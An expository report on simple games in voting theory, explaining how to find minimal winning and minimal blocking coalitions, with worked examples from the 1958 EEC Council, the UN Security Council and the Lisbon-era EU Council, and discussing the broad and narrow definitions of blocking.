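# Minimal winning and minimal blocking coalitions: how to find who holds power under a voting rule

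## Voting rules as simple games

A simple game is a mathematical description of a yes-or-no voting rule. It specifies which groups of voters can pass a proposal when all their members vote for it, and leaves out everything else, such as who gets on with whom and how likely a group is to agree. Game theorists and political scientists use simple games to study voting power, meaning what the rule itself lets each voter do. A voter can be a person, or a party or state that votes as a single unit.

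Much of the subject uses two kinds of coalition. A minimal winning coalition can pass a proposal and a minimal blocking coalition can stop one, but neither could do so if it lost any member. A complete list of either kind determines the whole voting rule, so anyone who has one list can compute the other.

Lists of coalitions are useful because the more obvious description of a voting rule, the number of votes each member holds, can mislead. Suppose three parties hold 4, 3 and 2 seats, and a motion needs 5 seats to pass. The largest party has twice as many seats as the smallest, but any two parties can pass a motion together and no party can pass one alone, so all three are in the same position. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The Topology of Simple Games*, use these numbers to show that a rule can be a two-out-of-three majority without looking like one.

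In the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), from 1958 to 1972, West Germany had four votes and Luxembourg had one, but under the main version of the rule, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. The economist Dennis Leech observes that the vote figures might lead someone to assume that the small countries had disproportionately large influence, since Luxembourg had a quarter as many votes as West Germany, a far bigger country.

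### Players, coalitions and critical members

A *player* is a voter, or a party or state that votes as one. A *coalition* is any set of players, whether or not they have agreed to cooperate. When a proposal comes to a vote, the coalition that matters is the set of players who vote yes. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the one containing every player.

A *simple game* consists of a finite set of players and a rule that classifies each coalition of players as *winning* or *losing*. A coalition is winning if a proposal passes when exactly its members vote yes. The rule must satisfy one condition, *monotonicity*, which means that adding players to a winning coalition never makes it losing (if S wins and S ⊆ T, then T wins). This excludes only rules under which an extra yes vote could defeat a proposal.

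Most authors, including Kirsch and Langner (2018) in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*, also require that the coalition of all players wins and that the empty coalition loses. This excludes the rule under which every bill fails and the rule under which every bill passes. Machover and Terrington (2014), in *Mathematical structures of simple voting games*, keep both rules because they make the algebra neater, but concede that they are pretty useless for making decisions. The choice makes no practical difference, and this report follows the usual convention of excluding them.

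A more serious restriction is that a simple game allows only yes and no votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, cite the United Nations Security Council as a body that does not fit this restriction. A permanent member's abstention there has a different effect from either a yes or a no, so no simple game represents the rule exactly.

A winning coalition may include members it does not need. A member is *critical* if the coalition would lose without that member. A *swing* is a pair consisting of a winning coalition and one of its critical members. A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition in which every member is critical.

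The three parties above, A, B and C, have 4, 3 and 2 seats. The coalition ABC has 9 seats, and any one party can leave without bringing the total below 5, so nobody is critical in it. In AB, which has 7 seats, both parties are critical, as they are in AC and BC. The game therefore has three minimal winning coalitions and six swings, two for each party.

Some texts instead define a minimal winning coalition as a winning coalition S with no smaller winning coalition inside it. The two definitions agree because if a smaller coalition T inside S won, then by monotonicity S would still win after losing any player not in T, so that player would not be critical. It is therefore enough to test the removal of each player separately.

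### Why the minimal list is enough

The list is useful because a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition. One direction follows from monotonicity, since if S contains a minimal winning coalition, then S also wins.

For the other direction, let S be any winning coalition. If some member is not critical, removing that member leaves a winning coalition. Since S is finite, repeating this step must eventually stop, and it stops before reaching the empty coalition, which loses. Every member of the remaining winning coalition is critical, so it is a minimal winning coalition contained in S.

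The list of players and the list of minimal winning coalitions are enough to reconstruct the entire game. Valentiner and Volić give an example with four players, in which the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}. The only other winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the remaining eleven coalitions lose. To test whether a coalition wins, one checks whether it contains any of the minimal winning coalitions. Polyméris and Riquelme (2013), in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem*, describe this test as efficient relative to the length of the list. *A toric approach to social choice theory* (2026) also describes each weighted voting system completely by its minimal winning coalitions.

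No set on the list contains another. If it did, the larger set would have a member outside the smaller one, and that member could leave without making the coalition lose, so the larger set would not be minimal. Machover and Terrington state the converse too: any collection of coalitions in which none contains another is the minimal winning list of some game. The game is easy to write down. Declare a coalition winning if it contains a set in the collection, and the minimal winning coalitions are then exactly the sets one started with. (The conventions about the empty coalition and the coalition of all players exclude two degenerate collections, the one with no sets in it and the one whose only set is empty.)

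Kirsch and Langner report 18 possible games for three players, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. The list of minimal winning coalitions for any one game is much shorter. By a theorem that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928, a list for n players has at most as many coalitions as there are ways to choose n/2 of the n players (rounding n/2 down if n is odd). For six players, the maximum is 20 of the 64 coalitions.

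### Weighted, proper and strong games

A simple game is *weighted* if one can give each player a non-negative weight and fix a quota so that a coalition wins exactly when its total weight reaches the quota. The standard notation puts the quota first, so the three-party example is written [5; 4, 3, 2]. Different weights can describe the same game, as [2; 1, 1, 1] does here because it has the same winning coalitions. This is a good reason to prefer the list of minimal winning coalitions, which is unique for each game.

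Some games cannot be described by weights and a quota. Valentiner and Volić give an example with four players, where the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If weights existed, each of these pairs would weigh at least the quota q, so the four players would weigh at least 2q in total. But {1, 3} and {2, 4} both lose, so each would weigh less than q and the total would be less than 2q, which is a contradiction. The procedure for amending the Canadian constitution is a real rule that has no weights, but it has a list of minimal winning coalitions like any other game.

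A game is *proper* if no two disjoint coalitions both win. A committee of two people who must both agree is proper, because the only winning coalition is the pair. A game is *strong* if a coalition and its complement (all the players outside it) never both lose. The two-person committee is not strong, because each person alone loses, and a disagreement leaves the matter where it was. If either person could act alone, the game would be strong, because the only losing coalition would be the empty one, and its complement wins. But it would not be proper, because each person would win separately. The three-party game is both proper and strong.

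The same weights can give very different games as the quota changes. Airiau's university lecture slides, *Cooperative Games*, work through weights of 4, 2 and 1 for every quota from 1 to 7. The results are shown below for players A, B and C. The last two columns follow directly from the definitions.

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Proper | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | no | yes |
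| 2 | A, B | no | yes |
| 3 | A, BC | no | yes |
| 4 | A | yes | yes |
| 5 | AB, AC | yes | no |
| 6 | AB | yes | no |
| 7 | ABC | yes | no |

Player C has one of the seven votes in every row. C can pass a proposal alone at quota 1 and block any proposal alone at quota 7, but never affects the outcome at quotas 2, 4 and 6. Although B has twice C's weight, the two are interchangeable at quotas 1, 3, 5 and 7.

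A weighted game is proper if the quota is more than half the total weight, because two disjoint winning coalitions would then need more weight than there is. Such a game is not necessarily strong. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], for example, both sides lose if the voters split two against two.

Whether a voting rule should be proper and strong depends partly on its purpose. Polyméris and Riquelme report the usual arguments that without properness a body could make contradictory decisions, and that without strongness a losing coalition can obstruct a decision and leave the issue unresolved. They conclude that games should ideally be both. That seems too strict for voting rules in general. Many bodies require more than a simple majority so that the status quo stands when opinion is divided, and those rules are usually not strong. Felsenthal and Machover defend even improper rules for certain special purposes.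 If any two members of a four-member committee can add an item to its agenda, two disjoint pairs can each add one, and the only result is a longer agenda.

### Where the idea came from

As far as Felsenthal and Machover know, the first person to consider how to measure voting power was Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that the large states would have too much power in the US House of Representatives if each state's members always voted as a bloc, and in a 1788 pamphlet he explained why power is different from weight. His rough measure of a state's power seems to have depended on how many minimal winning coalitions it belonged to. Martin was right about the general point, but his example does not illustrate it well. Felsenthal and Machover treat the thirteen state blocs as a weighted game with 65 votes and a quota of 33, and find that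 by a standard modern measure each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes. Weights are therefore sometimes a good guide to power, but one has to examine the winning coalitions to know when they are.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formally introduced simple games in 1944, in a chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They worked within the theory of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a coalition won exactly when the players outside it lost. In present terms, they considered only games that are both proper and strong. Polyméris and Riquelme trace weighted games to the same book.

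*Simple Games*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1954), studies the structure of games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent" and includes a table of all such games with up to four players. Shapley (1962) followed it with an article of the same title in the journal *Behavioral Science*, which Valentiner and Volić credit with the general definition of a simple game. The article uses parliaments as its motivating case because coalitions there are either all-powerful or ineffectual.

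### The Council of 1958 to 1972

The EEC had six member states, and its Council of Ministers was small enough to analyse by hand. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in Rome in 1957, gave France, Germany and Italy 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, for a total of 17. In weighted votes, 12 votes were enough to pass a measure if the Treaty required a prior proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. Otherwise, the 12 votes had to come from at least four states.

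Textbooks often mention only the first of these rules, a habit that *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) criticises. France, Germany and Italy had exactly 12 votes between them, so they could pass a Commission proposal on their own under the first rule but needed a fourth state under the second. The running example is the first rule, written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] in the notation above. Under this rule, abstaining had the same effect as voting no, because it added nothing towards the 12 votes.

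Write F, G, I, B, N and L for the six states. As Kirsch and Langner record, the game has four minimal winning coalitions:

- FGI: France, Germany and Italy
- FGBN: France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands
- FIBN: France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands
- GIBN: Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands

Each of the four coalitions has exactly 12 votes, so it loses if any member leaves. The list is also complete. A coalition with all three large states contains FGI. A coalition with exactly two of them gets 8 votes from them and needs 4 more, which it can get only by including both Belgium and the Netherlands. A coalition with one large state or none has at most 9 votes and loses.

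Of the 64 possible coalitions, 14 win, and each of these contains at least one set on the list. FGIB wins but is not on the list. It has 14 votes, so Belgium can leave without changing the result, but France, Germany and Italy are each critical, and the coalition contributes three swings. The game is proper because the quota of 12 is more than half of the 17 votes. It is not strong, because if France, Germany and Luxembourg vote against Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, the sides have 9 and 8 votes, and neither can pass anything.

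The four sets are enough to determine which proposals pass, without the weights or the quota. Every later step, from finding the blocking coalitions to measuring each state's power, starts from these sets.

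## How to write a voting rule as a list of minimal winning coalitions

The 1958 Council had only six states, so one can find its minimal winning coalitions by counting the large states in each coalition. Larger bodies need a procedure, and the right one depends on whether the rule consists of weights and a quota or of several conditions linked by "or" or "and".

### Rules with weights

Put the players in order from heaviest to lightest, with ties in any order. Go down the order, deciding for each player whether to include it, and keep a running total. When the total reaches the quota, write the coalition down and add nobody else. If the total could not reach the quota even with every remaining player, go back to the last choice.

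Every coalition this search finds is minimal. The lightest member joins last, and the total is below the quota until then, so the coalition loses if that member leaves. Every other member has at least as much weight, so the coalition also loses if any one of them leaves. The search also finds every minimal winning coalition, because when the members of such a coalition join from heaviest to lightest, the total stays below the quota until the last one joins.

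For the 1958 Council, with a quota of 12, the search runs as follows:

- France and Germany have 8 votes. Italy brings the total to 12, which gives FGI. Without Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands together bring it to 12, which gives FGBN. If either of those two is also missing, the total cannot pass 11.
- France without Germany works the same way if Italy joins, and gives FIBN. Without Italy as well, the total cannot pass 9.
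- Without France, both Germany and Italy must join, and they again need Belgium and the Netherlands, which gives GIBN.

Luxembourg comes last in the order, so it could complete a coalition only if the votes already counted added up to exactly 11. That never happens, because the other five states all have even numbers of votes, as Kurz (2012) points out in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*.

All four coalitions have exactly 12 votes, but a minimal winning coalition can have far more votes than the quota. Kaniovski and Kurz (2018), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, use the game [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], in which any two of the three largest players form a minimal winning coalition. The two largest have 93 votes together, but their coalition is minimal because neither has 51 alone. A minimal winning coalition also need not have the fewest members, since FGBN has four and FGI has three.

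Sometimes the rule is unwritten, and one can only ask whether a given coalition would win. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, designs questioning procedures for this situation. The coalitions there are sets of decision criteria rather than voters, but the mathematics is the same. Monotonicity saves many questions, because if a coalition wins, so does every coalition that contains it, and if it loses, so does every coalition inside it.

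### Rules with "or" and "and"

If a proposal passes when it satisfies either of two rules, a coalition wins if it contains a set from either rule's list. The new list consists of the two lists merged, without repeats or any set that contains another. For example, suppose four players pass a proposal if players 1 and 2 both agree, or if any three players agree. The merged list is {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Removing the second and third sets, which contain {1, 2}, leaves {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

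If a proposal must satisfy both rules, a winning coalition has to contain the union A ∪ B of some set A from the first list and some set B from the second. The minimal winning coalitions are what remains of all such unions after deleting repeats and every set that contains another. With three or more rules, the first two lists can be combined this way, then the result combined with the next list, and so on.

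Valentiner and Volić describe a game with four players in which a coalition needs at least one of players 1 and 2 and at least one of players 3 and 4. The lists for these two requirements are {1}, {2} and {3}, {4}. Combining each set on the first list with each set on the second gives the correct list, which is {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Keeping only the sets that appear on both lists would be wrong, because the lists have no set in common and an empty list would mean that no proposal could pass.

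The mistake probably comes from a true statement about full lists. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) defines the "and" of two games as the game whose winning coalitions are those that win in both. Intersecting the two lists is therefore correct for lists of all winning coalitions, but not for lists of minimal ones, because a coalition can be minimal under the combined rule without being minimal under either part. The error appears in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025), which gives the minimal list of an "and" game as the intersection of the two minimal lists, and that of an "or" game as their union with no deletions.

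The error can be harder to spot, as in the 1958 Council. Without a Commission proposal, a measure needed 12 votes and the support of at least four states. The first condition has the four minimal winning coalitions above, and the second has 15, one for each choice of four states from six. The 60 unions reduce to six minimal sets: FGIB, FGIN, FGIL, FGBN, FIBN and GIBN. Intersecting the lists would leave only the last three, which looks plausible but makes France, Germany, Italy and Belgium a losing coalition, although they are four states with 14 votes. The correct list also includes Luxembourg, which could matter under this rule by supplying the fourth state.

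### The UN Security Council

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. On matters other than procedure, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Suppose for now that each permanent member must vote yes.

This is an "and" rule. The condition of nine votes out of fifteen has 5,005 minimal winning coalitions, and the condition on the permanent members has one. Each union contains all five permanent members and at least four others. Deleting the non-minimal unions leaves those with exactly four others, and there are 210 ways to choose four members from ten. The phrase "the five permanent members and any four others" describes all 210, so there is no need to write them out.

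A single set of weights gives the same list. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, give each elected member a weight of 1 and each permanent member a weight of x, with a quota of q. A coalition of four permanent members and all ten elected members must lose, so 4x + 10 < q. A coalition of all five permanent members and four elected members must win, so 5x + 4 ≥ q. Together these require x > 6, and the smallest whole number that works is 7, with a quota of 39. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, instead give permanent members a weight of 10 and use a quota of 54, which produces the same 210 coalitions.

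### The EU Council under the Lisbon treaty

The present EU Council uses both "and" and "or". The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a web page last reviewed in February 2026, gives the current thresholds for the standard procedure. With 27 member states, a proposal passes under this rule:

(population rule **and** state-count rule) **or** (all but three states)

The population rule requires the states in favour to have at least 65% of the EU's population. The state-count rule requires at least 55% of the states, which means 15. The last part lets any 24 states pass a proposal, whatever their population. *The Conception of Blocking Power as a Key* (Sozański 2014) sets out this structure beside the treaty text. *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel 2015) gives an equivalent form: the state-count rule **and** (the population rule **or** at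 least 24 states). The two forms agree because any 24 states already satisfy the state-count rule.

The minimal winning coalitions have between 15 and 24 members. Any 15 states with at least 65% of the population form one, because removing any member leaves only 14. A larger coalition that meets the population rule is minimal if it loses when its least populous member leaves. Any 24 states with less than 65% of the population are also minimal, because any 23 of them would lose.

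Ley and Merkert note that it is enough to test the removal of the least populous member, even though this is not a weighted game. A more populous state is always at least as useful to a coalition as a less populous one. Without such a ranking, one has to test every member.

Kurz and Napel count 30,340,718 winning coalitions for the 28 states of 2014, and 8,248,125 of them are minimal. Only ten winning coalitions depend on the "all but three" clause. Each leaves out three large states, such as Germany, France and Italy, that together have more than 35% of the population.

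The clause therefore changes very few outcomes, but it makes the rule much harder to express with "and" alone. Two weighted games are enough if the clause is left out. Kurz and Napel could show only that the full rule needs a minimum of somewhere between 7 and 13,368. Ley and Merkert found a set of eight, which matches the best lower bound that other researchers had proved, so the minimum for the 2014 populations is exactly eight. Expressing the rule with "or" alone takes at least 2,000 weighted games.

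Exact populations are important. Sozański's model simplifies the calculation by using weights that add up to 1,000, but Kurz and Napel warn that rounding changes the set of winning coalitions, which means analysing the wrong rule. In the 2014 data, a winning and a losing coalition that include the same large states can differ in population by as few as three citizens.

### Choosing the players and handling abstention

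Before listing the coalitions, you have to decide who the players are. Kaniovski and Kurz point out that a parliament is a weighted game between parties only if party discipline is absolute. Suppose the weights 47, 46, 5 and 2 are the seats of four parties in a parliament of 100. If each party votes as a bloc, there are three minimal winning coalitions. If all 100 members vote independently, any 51 of them form a minimal winning coalition, so there are about 10²⁹ such coalitions.

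When some players form a bloc, you can update the list by replacing the bloc's members in every set with the bloc itself, then deleting repeats and every set that contains another. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues call the result the quotient game. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had always voted together in the 1958 Council, the four coalitions would have become FGI, FGX, FIX and GIX, where X is the bloc. Any three of the four players could then have passed a Commission proposal, so the bloc would have had the same position as France.

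Abstention raises a different problem, because a simple game has only two kinds of vote. This causes no difficulty in the EU Council, where an abstention counts as a vote against. In the Security Council, however, a permanent member can abstain without vetoing a resolution. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces this practice to a Soviet abstention in April 1946, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in 1971. Resolution 344 passed in 1973 without a yes vote from any permanent member, and resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with a yes vote from only one, France. Neither group of yes voters contains any of the 210 minimal winning coalitions, so the yes-or-no model wrongly implies that both resolutions failed.

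In practice, a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. Felsenthal and Machover give permanent members three options and elected members two, and find that 9,949 of the 248,832 possible voting patterns pass a resolution. Their table of cases shows that 5,005 of these have exactly nine yes votes. These 5,005 patterns are the nearest equivalent of minimal winning coalitions, because nobody can reduce their support, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, without defeating the resolution. All five permanent members vote yes in only 210 of them.

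Felsenthal and Machover complained in *Models and reality* (2002) that the voting-power literature misreports real rules by leaving out abstention. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) still treats yes votes from all five permanent members as a requirement. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) uses the same model but states that it ignores abstention for simplicity, and disclosing this seems the better practice. The list of 210 coalitions is a good model of a strict reading of the Charter, but not of how the Security Council votes.

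### Checking the list

A finished list should pass several tests:

- No set on the list contains another.
- Every set wins under the original rule, and loses if any one member leaves.
- Swapping two players with the same role leaves the list unchanged. In the 1958 list, one can exchange France and Germany, or Belgium and the Netherlands.
- If the rule is proper, every two sets on the list share a member. {1, 3} and {2, 4} in the four-player example do not, so that game is not proper.

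A list can pass all of these tests and still be missing sets. It is complete if the largest coalitions that contain no set on the list all lose under the original rule, because every smaller coalition inside them then loses too. In the 1958 Council, these coalitions have 9 or 11 votes, so they lose and the list is complete. In the Security Council, they are either four permanent members and all ten elected ones, or five permanent members and three elected ones. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* shows that both have a weight of 38, one short of the quota.

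### How long the list can get

Some rules reach Sperner's bound. For example, if any three of six players can pass a proposal, the list has the maximum of 20 sets. Most real lists are shorter. The 1958 Council's list has four sets, and the Security Council's has 210 out of a possible 6,435 for fifteen players. The Lisbon list was about a fifth of the maximum length for 28 players, which is 40,116,600 sets.

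The number of different games grows much faster. In the table below, the third column comes from Kirsch and Langner. The last two columns treat games as the same if they differ only in the names of the players. They use figures from *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* (Fihman, Van Hirtum and Plessl, 2026) and from Kurz. The 2026 paper also counts the two rules under which everything passes or everything fails, which the table leaves out.

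| Players | Longest possible list | Different games | Games, ignoring names | Weighted games, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 166 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 7,579 | 208 | 117 |
| 6 | 20 | 7,828,352 | 16,351 | 1,111 |
| 7 | 35 | 2,414,682,040,996 | 490,013,146 | 29,373 |
| 8 | 70 | 56,130,437,228,687,557,907,786 | 1,392,195,548,889,993,356 | 2,730,164 |

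Every game with up to three players is weighted, but with six players only about one in fifteen is, and with eight almost none are. Mathematicians have calculated the exact number of games for nine players (about 2.9 × 10⁴¹). For ten players, Fihman and colleagues can only estimate the number, at about 8.9 × 10⁷⁸.

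## Which definition of a blocking coalition to use

In the 1958 Council, France and Germany could stop any Commission proposal by voting against it, because the other four states had only 9 votes. They could not pass one, because they had only 8 votes. Such a pair is a blocking coalition under any definition. Authors disagree about whether the term also covers coalitions like France, Germany and Italy, which could both stop and pass any proposal.

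In the *broad sense*, a coalition blocks if its complement loses. The *narrow sense* also requires the coalition itself to lose. France, Germany and Italy together block in the broad sense, because the other three states have only 5 votes. They do not block in the narrow sense, because together they win.

In the 1958 Council, a coalition blocks in the broad sense if it has at least 6 of the 17 votes, which leaves at most 11 for everyone else. It blocks in the narrow sense if it has between 6 and 11. Of the 64 coalitions, 50 block in the broad sense and 36 in the narrow sense, which excludes the 14 winning coalitions.

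In any proper game, every winning coalition blocks in the broad sense, because its complement loses. In an improper game, a winning coalition may not block. For example, in the four-member committee with the two-member agenda rule, a pair wins but does not block, because the other two members can add the item without them.

### Who uses which sense

The narrow sense is older. *Block Design Games* (Hoffman and Richardson, 1961) uses it and takes its terminology from unpublished lectures that Shapley gave at Princeton. Shapley's 1962 article and *On the design of voting games* (Sozański and Carreras, 2004) also use it. So do the lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games*, which explain that the members of a blocking coalition have "the power to lose" but not the power to win.

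Felsenthal and Machover use the broad sense. In a 1998 passage that Sozański quotes, they concede that Shapley's sense agrees with "common political parlance", but they follow later work on voting power, which had shifted to the broad sense.

Sozański wants to reverse that shift, mainly so that the theory of blocking matches political practice. EU documents speak of a "blocking minority", and nobody would use that phrase for a coalition large enough to pass a law. Sozański also wants to measure the power to block separately from the power to win, which is difficult if every winning coalition counts as a blocking one.

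In the narrow sense, however, France and Germany are a blocking coalition but France, Germany and Italy are not, even though the three can still stop everything that the two could. The main argument for the broad sense is that a blocking coalition still blocks when it gains members, so the blocking coalitions are the winning coalitions of another simple game.

### The dual game

The *dual game* has the same players as the original game, and a coalition wins in it exactly when its complement loses in the original. If v(S) is 1 when S wins and 0 when S loses, and N is the set of all players, the dual v* is

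v*(S) = 1 − v(N∖S).

The winning coalitions of the dual are the blocking coalitions of the original game, in the broad sense. The dual is also a simple game, because adding players to a blocking coalition removes them from its complement, and a losing complement still loses with fewer players.

In the table of games with weights 4, 2 and 1, A can pass a proposal at quota 5 with either B or C. Either A alone or B and C together can stop one, and these are the minimal winning coalitions at quota 3. The games at quotas 3 and 5 are therefore duals, as are those at 2 and 6 and at 1 and 7. The game at quota 4 is its own dual.

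These games come in pairs because the dual of the dual is the original game. By the definition of the dual, a coalition S wins in the dual of the dual exactly when N∖S loses in the dual, and N∖S loses in the dual exactly when its complement, S, wins in the original game. In symbols, v**(S) = 1 − v*(N∖S) = 1 − (1 − v(S)) = v(S).

Taking the dual also exchanges "and" with "or", a standard result that Valentiner and Volić include. If a proposal must satisfy two rules, a coalition can stop it by blocking under either one, but if one rule is enough, the coalition has to block under both. In the present EU Council, a coalition therefore blocks if it has at least four states and either more than 35% of the population or at least 13 states. The four-state requirement is the dual of the "all but three" clause, and the Lisbon treaty words it in this blocking form: "A blocking minority must include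 at least four Council members".

Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, applies the dual to the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. Abe requires an index to give each player the same power in a game and in its dual, so measuring power through winning coalitions or through blocking coalitions gives the same result. Abe can then require transfer, a condition on how power changes when two rules are combined, only for games without a vetoer (a player without whom no coalition wins).

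A vetoer can block alone, so in the dual it becomes a passer, a player who wins alone. A game without a dictator cannot have both a vetoer and a passer. If it has a vetoer, its dual therefore has none, and the condition applies to the game through its dual.

### Why duality needs the broad sense

The coalition of all players wins in every simple game, so it never blocks in the narrow sense. The set of coalitions that block in the narrow sense therefore cannot be the set of winning coalitions of any simple game.

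Valentiner and Volić define a blocking coalition as a losing coalition whose complement also loses, but then state that the winning coalitions of the dual are the blocking coalitions of the original. One of their own examples is a counterexample. In the four-player game where a coalition needs at least one of players 1 and 2 and at least one of players 3 and 4 to win, {1, 2, 3} wins in the dual because player 4 alone loses in the original. But {1, 2, 3} also wins in the original, so it does not block under their definition. The statement is correct if a blocking coalition is defined as any coalition whose complement loses.

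The narrow sense can also lose information about the game. The table shows four different games with four players. In the table, 13 means {1, 3}.

| Minimal winning coalitions | Minimal blocking, broad | Minimal blocking, narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 234 | 12, 13, 14, 34 | 12, 34 |
| 23, 24, 134 | 12, 23, 24, 34 | 12, 34 |
| 13, 23, 124 | 12, 13, 23, 34 | 12, 34 |
| 14, 24, 123 | 12, 14, 24, 34 | 12, 34 |

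Player 1 is strongest in the first game, player 2 in the second, player 3 in the third and player 4 in the fourth. The list of minimal blocking coalitions is different in each game under the broad definition, but the same in all four under the narrow one. Listing every narrow blocking coalition instead of only the minimal ones does not help, because 12 and 34 are the only ones. A reader can tell from them that a vote of 12 against 34 ends in deadlock, but not which side wins a vote of 13 against 24. Five improper games also have 12 and 34 as their only narrow blocking coalitions.

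Carreras analyses when this happens. Some families of narrow blocking coalitions determine the game, but if a nonempty family does not, at least three games share it. The 1958 Council's family determines its game, because each of the other 28 coalitions either contains one of the 36 narrow blocking coalitions, and so wins, or lies inside one, and so loses.

### How the two minimal lists are related

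The minimal blocking coalitions in the narrow sense are exactly those in the broad sense that do not win. The proof has two parts.

- Suppose C is minimal in the broad sense and does not win. Then C blocks in the narrow sense. No smaller coalition inside C blocks even in the broad sense, so C is also minimal in the narrow sense.
- Suppose C is minimal in the narrow sense. Then C loses and blocks in the broad sense. If a smaller coalition D inside C also blocked in the broad sense, D would lose by monotonicity, because C loses. D would then block in the narrow sense, which is impossible because C is minimal. So C is minimal in the broad sense and does not win.

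The narrow list is therefore the broad list with every winning coalition deleted. For the 1958 Council, the two lists are the same. Every winning coalition there includes at least two large states, which can block on their own with their 8 votes, so no winning coalition is a minimal blocking one.

In other games the deletion removes a great deal. Sozański gives an example, suggested by a reviewer, with five players. The minimal winning coalitions are all the groups of three except 123 and 345, which leaves eight:

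124, 125, 134, 135, 145, 234, 235, 245

No pair wins, and every group of four does. The pair 12 blocks because its complement, 345, loses, and 45 blocks because 123 loses. No other pair blocks. A group of three that blocks is minimal only if it contains neither 12 nor 45, which leaves four groups. The two lists are:

- **broad:** 12, 45, 134, 135, 234, 235
- **narrow:** 12, 45

Player 3 belongs to four of the minimal winning coalitions but to none of the blocking coalitions on the narrow list. Sozański takes this as evidence that the power to win and the power to block are different, since a player can have one without the other.

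That conclusion depends on the definition. Suppose players 1 and 4 vote for a proposal and players 2 and 5 vote against it. If player 3 votes yes, it passes with the support of 134. If player 3 votes no, it fails. Players 2 and 5 could not have stopped it by themselves, so player 3 helped to block it. The narrow list leaves this out only because 235 could also have passed a proposal of its own. The example shows only that player 3 is never needed in a coalition that can block but not win.

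Vetoers raise a similar problem, because counting blocking coalitions in the narrow sense can fail to distinguish them from other players. In the game [7; 4, 3, 3], also from Sozański, nothing passes without player 1. The only blocking coalitions in the narrow sense are 1 and 23, so each of the three players is needed in exactly one. In the broad sense, player 1 is needed in three blocking coalitions (1, 12 and 13), while players 2 and 3 are each needed only in 23.

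### Games with no narrow blocking coalitions

In a self-dual game, the same coalitions can pass and stop proposals. No coalition can block without also being able to win, so there are no blocking coalitions in the narrow sense. For example, in the three-party game [5; 4, 3, 2], any two parties can pass a motion and any two can stop one. A list of blocking coalitions in the narrow sense would be empty, which could mislead readers into thinking that nobody can stop a motion.

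A game can have no narrow blocking coalitions without being self-dual. *The fundamental theorem of voting schemes* (1996) expresses the relevant properties in terms of blocking in the broad sense. A game is proper (the paper uses the word "simple") if every winning coalition blocks, and strong if every blocking coalition wins. A game therefore has no narrow blocking coalitions exactly when it is strong, and it is self-dual when it is both proper and strong.

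Looking for a narrow blocking coalition is a good way to check whether a game is self-dual. The game [7; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1], which Valentiner and Volić present as self-dual, is not, because it is proper but not strong. If each heavy player takes two light ones, both sides have 6 votes and both lose.

Hoffman and Richardson use narrow blocking coalitions for the same purpose, to show that many games based on geometric designs are not strong. In some of these games, the players are the points of a finite projective plane, a system of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point, and the minimal winning coalitions are the lines. The game on the plane with seven points and three on each line is strong, but the games on larger planes have narrow blocking coalitions.

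Under the broad definition, finding the smallest blocking coalition in such a game is trivial, because it is always a line. It is much harder under the narrow definition, and in 1961 Hoffman and Richardson listed the problem as unsolved for every plane except the one with 13 points. In that plane a line has four points, but the smallest narrow blocking coalition has six.

### Choosing a sense

The broad sense is better for computing the list of minimal blocking coalitions from the list of minimal winning coalitions, or the reverse, because the minimal blocking coalitions are then the minimal sets that share a member with every minimal winning coalition. It is also better for reconstructing a rule from its blocking coalitions and for checking whether a player can ever help stop a proposal.

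The narrow sense is useful for studying deadlock. The 1958 Council can split into two sides in 32 ways, and in 18 of them neither side can pass anything. Both sides of each of these 18 splits are blocking coalitions in the narrow sense, which makes 36 in total. The narrow sense also suits research on negotiations over a "blocking minority". Sozański's measure of blocking power, for example, counts small minimal blocking coalitions.

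If you need both lists, the broad one is the better starting point, because deleting the winning coalitions from it gives the narrow one. The four-player games above show that you can't always recover the broad list from the narrow one.

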